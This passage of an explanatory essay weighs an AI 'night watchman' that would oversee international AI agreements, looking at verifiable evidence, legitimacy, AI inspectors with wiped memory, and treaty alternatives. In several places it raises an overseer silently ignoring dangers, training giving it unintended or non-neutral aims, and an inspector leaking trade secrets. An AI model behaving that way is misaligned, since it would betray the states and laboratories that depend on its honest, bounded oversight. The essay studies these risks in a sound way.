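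People could verify some of an AI overseer's claims, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. If the overseer claimed that a company could break common encryption, it could prove this by decrypting a message that officials had chosen. If it reported that a laboratory was making a virus, inspectors could visit the laboratory. Founders could let the overseer act only on evidence that people can check, which would restore some independent oversight. Rost suggests limiting such a system to fields where people can judge the results. The rule would not help when the overseer reported nothing, since nobody would know whether it had missed a danger or ignored one. It would also be hard to apply to a prediction that a training run will produce an uncontrollable AI.

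*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) equates legitimacy with public recognition that someone exercises power rightfully. This requires publicly written rules, public reasons and a "credible second look" at decisions. A treaty could supply the written rules, but a second look is credible only if the reviewers can judge what they are reviewing, so this standard also depends on evidence that people can check.

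### What a machine could do better

An AI overseer's clearest advantage would be speed. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court order against a dangerous model might take about four weeks. An AI overseer could test the model and assess the evidence far faster, although the company would still need time to reply. It might also carry out its orders more impartially. It need not be motivated by money or promotion, and a system that never changed would avoid the risk that one of ten successive directors turns out to be corrupt. But a flaw in that system would affect every decision until someone noticed it, whereas a bad director eventually leaves.

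AI overseers could improve inspections the most. A human inspector who searches a laboratory for weapons can't forget the trade secrets she sees. One of Neyman's readers suggested that an AI inspector could examine everything, report only on the listed danger, and then have its memory wiped. It could also ask follow-up questions, unlike a fixed test that returns only "pass" or "fail". Another reader replied that people would not believe promises to search only for bioweapons, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes. The laboratory would need proof that the inspector had sent out nothing except its report before the wipe.

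An AI inspector could do this work for a human overseer without the power to give orders. The Wisconsin court similarly allowed judges to consult the software but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost doubts that this division would last if the machine became far more capable than the people it advised, because they could no longer judge independently.

The full night watchman depends above all on reliable alignment, which developers do not yet have. METR's reviewers were reassured about Anthropic's July models mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and that reason would not apply to a machine built to overpower every army. Training might also give the watchman aims that nobody intended. One of Neyman's readers argued that an AI system trained to be good would probably have many values besides neutrality, so the signatories could not trust it to be politically neutral. Dalrymple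 accepted that a single failure of his own proposed watchman could be final.

Some people doubt that states need such a powerful enforcer. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if racing to superintelligence is against every state's interest, rational states would mostly keep a treaty against it once they had some trust that others were too. Such a treaty would not stop terrorists, but it would remove one reason to build the watchman. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid its members to develop superintelligence "by any means", which would also rule out the watchman.

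An AI overseer also could not provide oversight while people are still building it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company solves alignment and puts a superhuman system in charge of global monitoring, but still needs time, trust and political support to make the monitoring work. Until then, the project to build the overseer would be one of the dangers that need oversight. The founders would therefore need a human overseer first, at least to supervise the development of the AI one.
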